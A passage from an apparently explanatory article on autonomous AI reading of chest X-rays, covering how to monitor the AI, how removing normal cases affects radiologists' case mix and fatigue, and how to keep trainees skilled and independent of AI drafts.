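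Asking radiologists directly is not reliable either. Dean's team studied a button that radiologists clicked to agree or disagree with the AI. In a set of cases where the two had agreed every time, the clicks showed only 70% agreement. Dean worries more about "human drift" than about drift in the software.

Hospitals can instead use the same independent readings that show how often radiologists make errors without a draft. These readings are easier to arrange than an audit of autonomous reports, because a radiologist has to read these X-rays anyway.

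### What happens to radiologists who see fewer normal X-rays

Nash and colleagues raise three concerns about the radiologists who read the X-rays the AI passes on. A list with more difficult cases could tire them and lead to errors. They could lose their sense of what normal looks like and start to call healthy patients abnormal. Trainees could see too few normal X-rays to learn to recognise them confidently, a skill that some consider harder than spotting disease.

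All three are plausible, but Nash and colleagues cite no data for any of them. Autonomous reporting could also reduce fatigue. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* attributes a heavy workload and a higher risk of errors to reading mostly normal X-rays in screening. Removing some of the normal X-rays could help radiologists concentrate, especially if the hospital doesn't fill all the saved time with complex scans.

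The case mix would also change less than these concerns suggest. In the trial by Storey and colleagues, radiologists reported about 53% of all X-rays as normal. Of the X-rays the AI would have passed on to radiologists, 43% were normal. Radiologists would therefore still see thousands of normal X-rays a year, though fewer of the easiest ones.

Radiologists would see some kinds of normal X-ray much less often. In the study by Dyer and colleagues, red dot cleared about half of the X-rays from patients under 40 but only 2% from patients over 70. A trainee would still see many worn spines and calcified aortas, but perhaps too few healthy young chests for comparison.

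Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks, adding random normal X-rays to radiologists' lists, and teaching lists of normal X-rays for trainees. The random X-rays could come from the audit, so the same reading time would serve both purposes. Trainees could also give second reports on X-rays the AI has cleared, but they should not be the only readers in an audit, because most of the AI's misses are subtle.

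Drafts preserve the case mix, but trainees who always start from one may get little practice at reaching their own conclusions. Dean is concerned about those who have worked with AI since their first day. Eun Kyoung Hong, the Stanford radiologist who judged the RSNA debate, worries about radiologists who don't have enough training to doubt the AI's output. Hospitals could require trainees to report some X-rays without a draft. If a senior radiologist checked these reports, they would also supply some of the independent readings.
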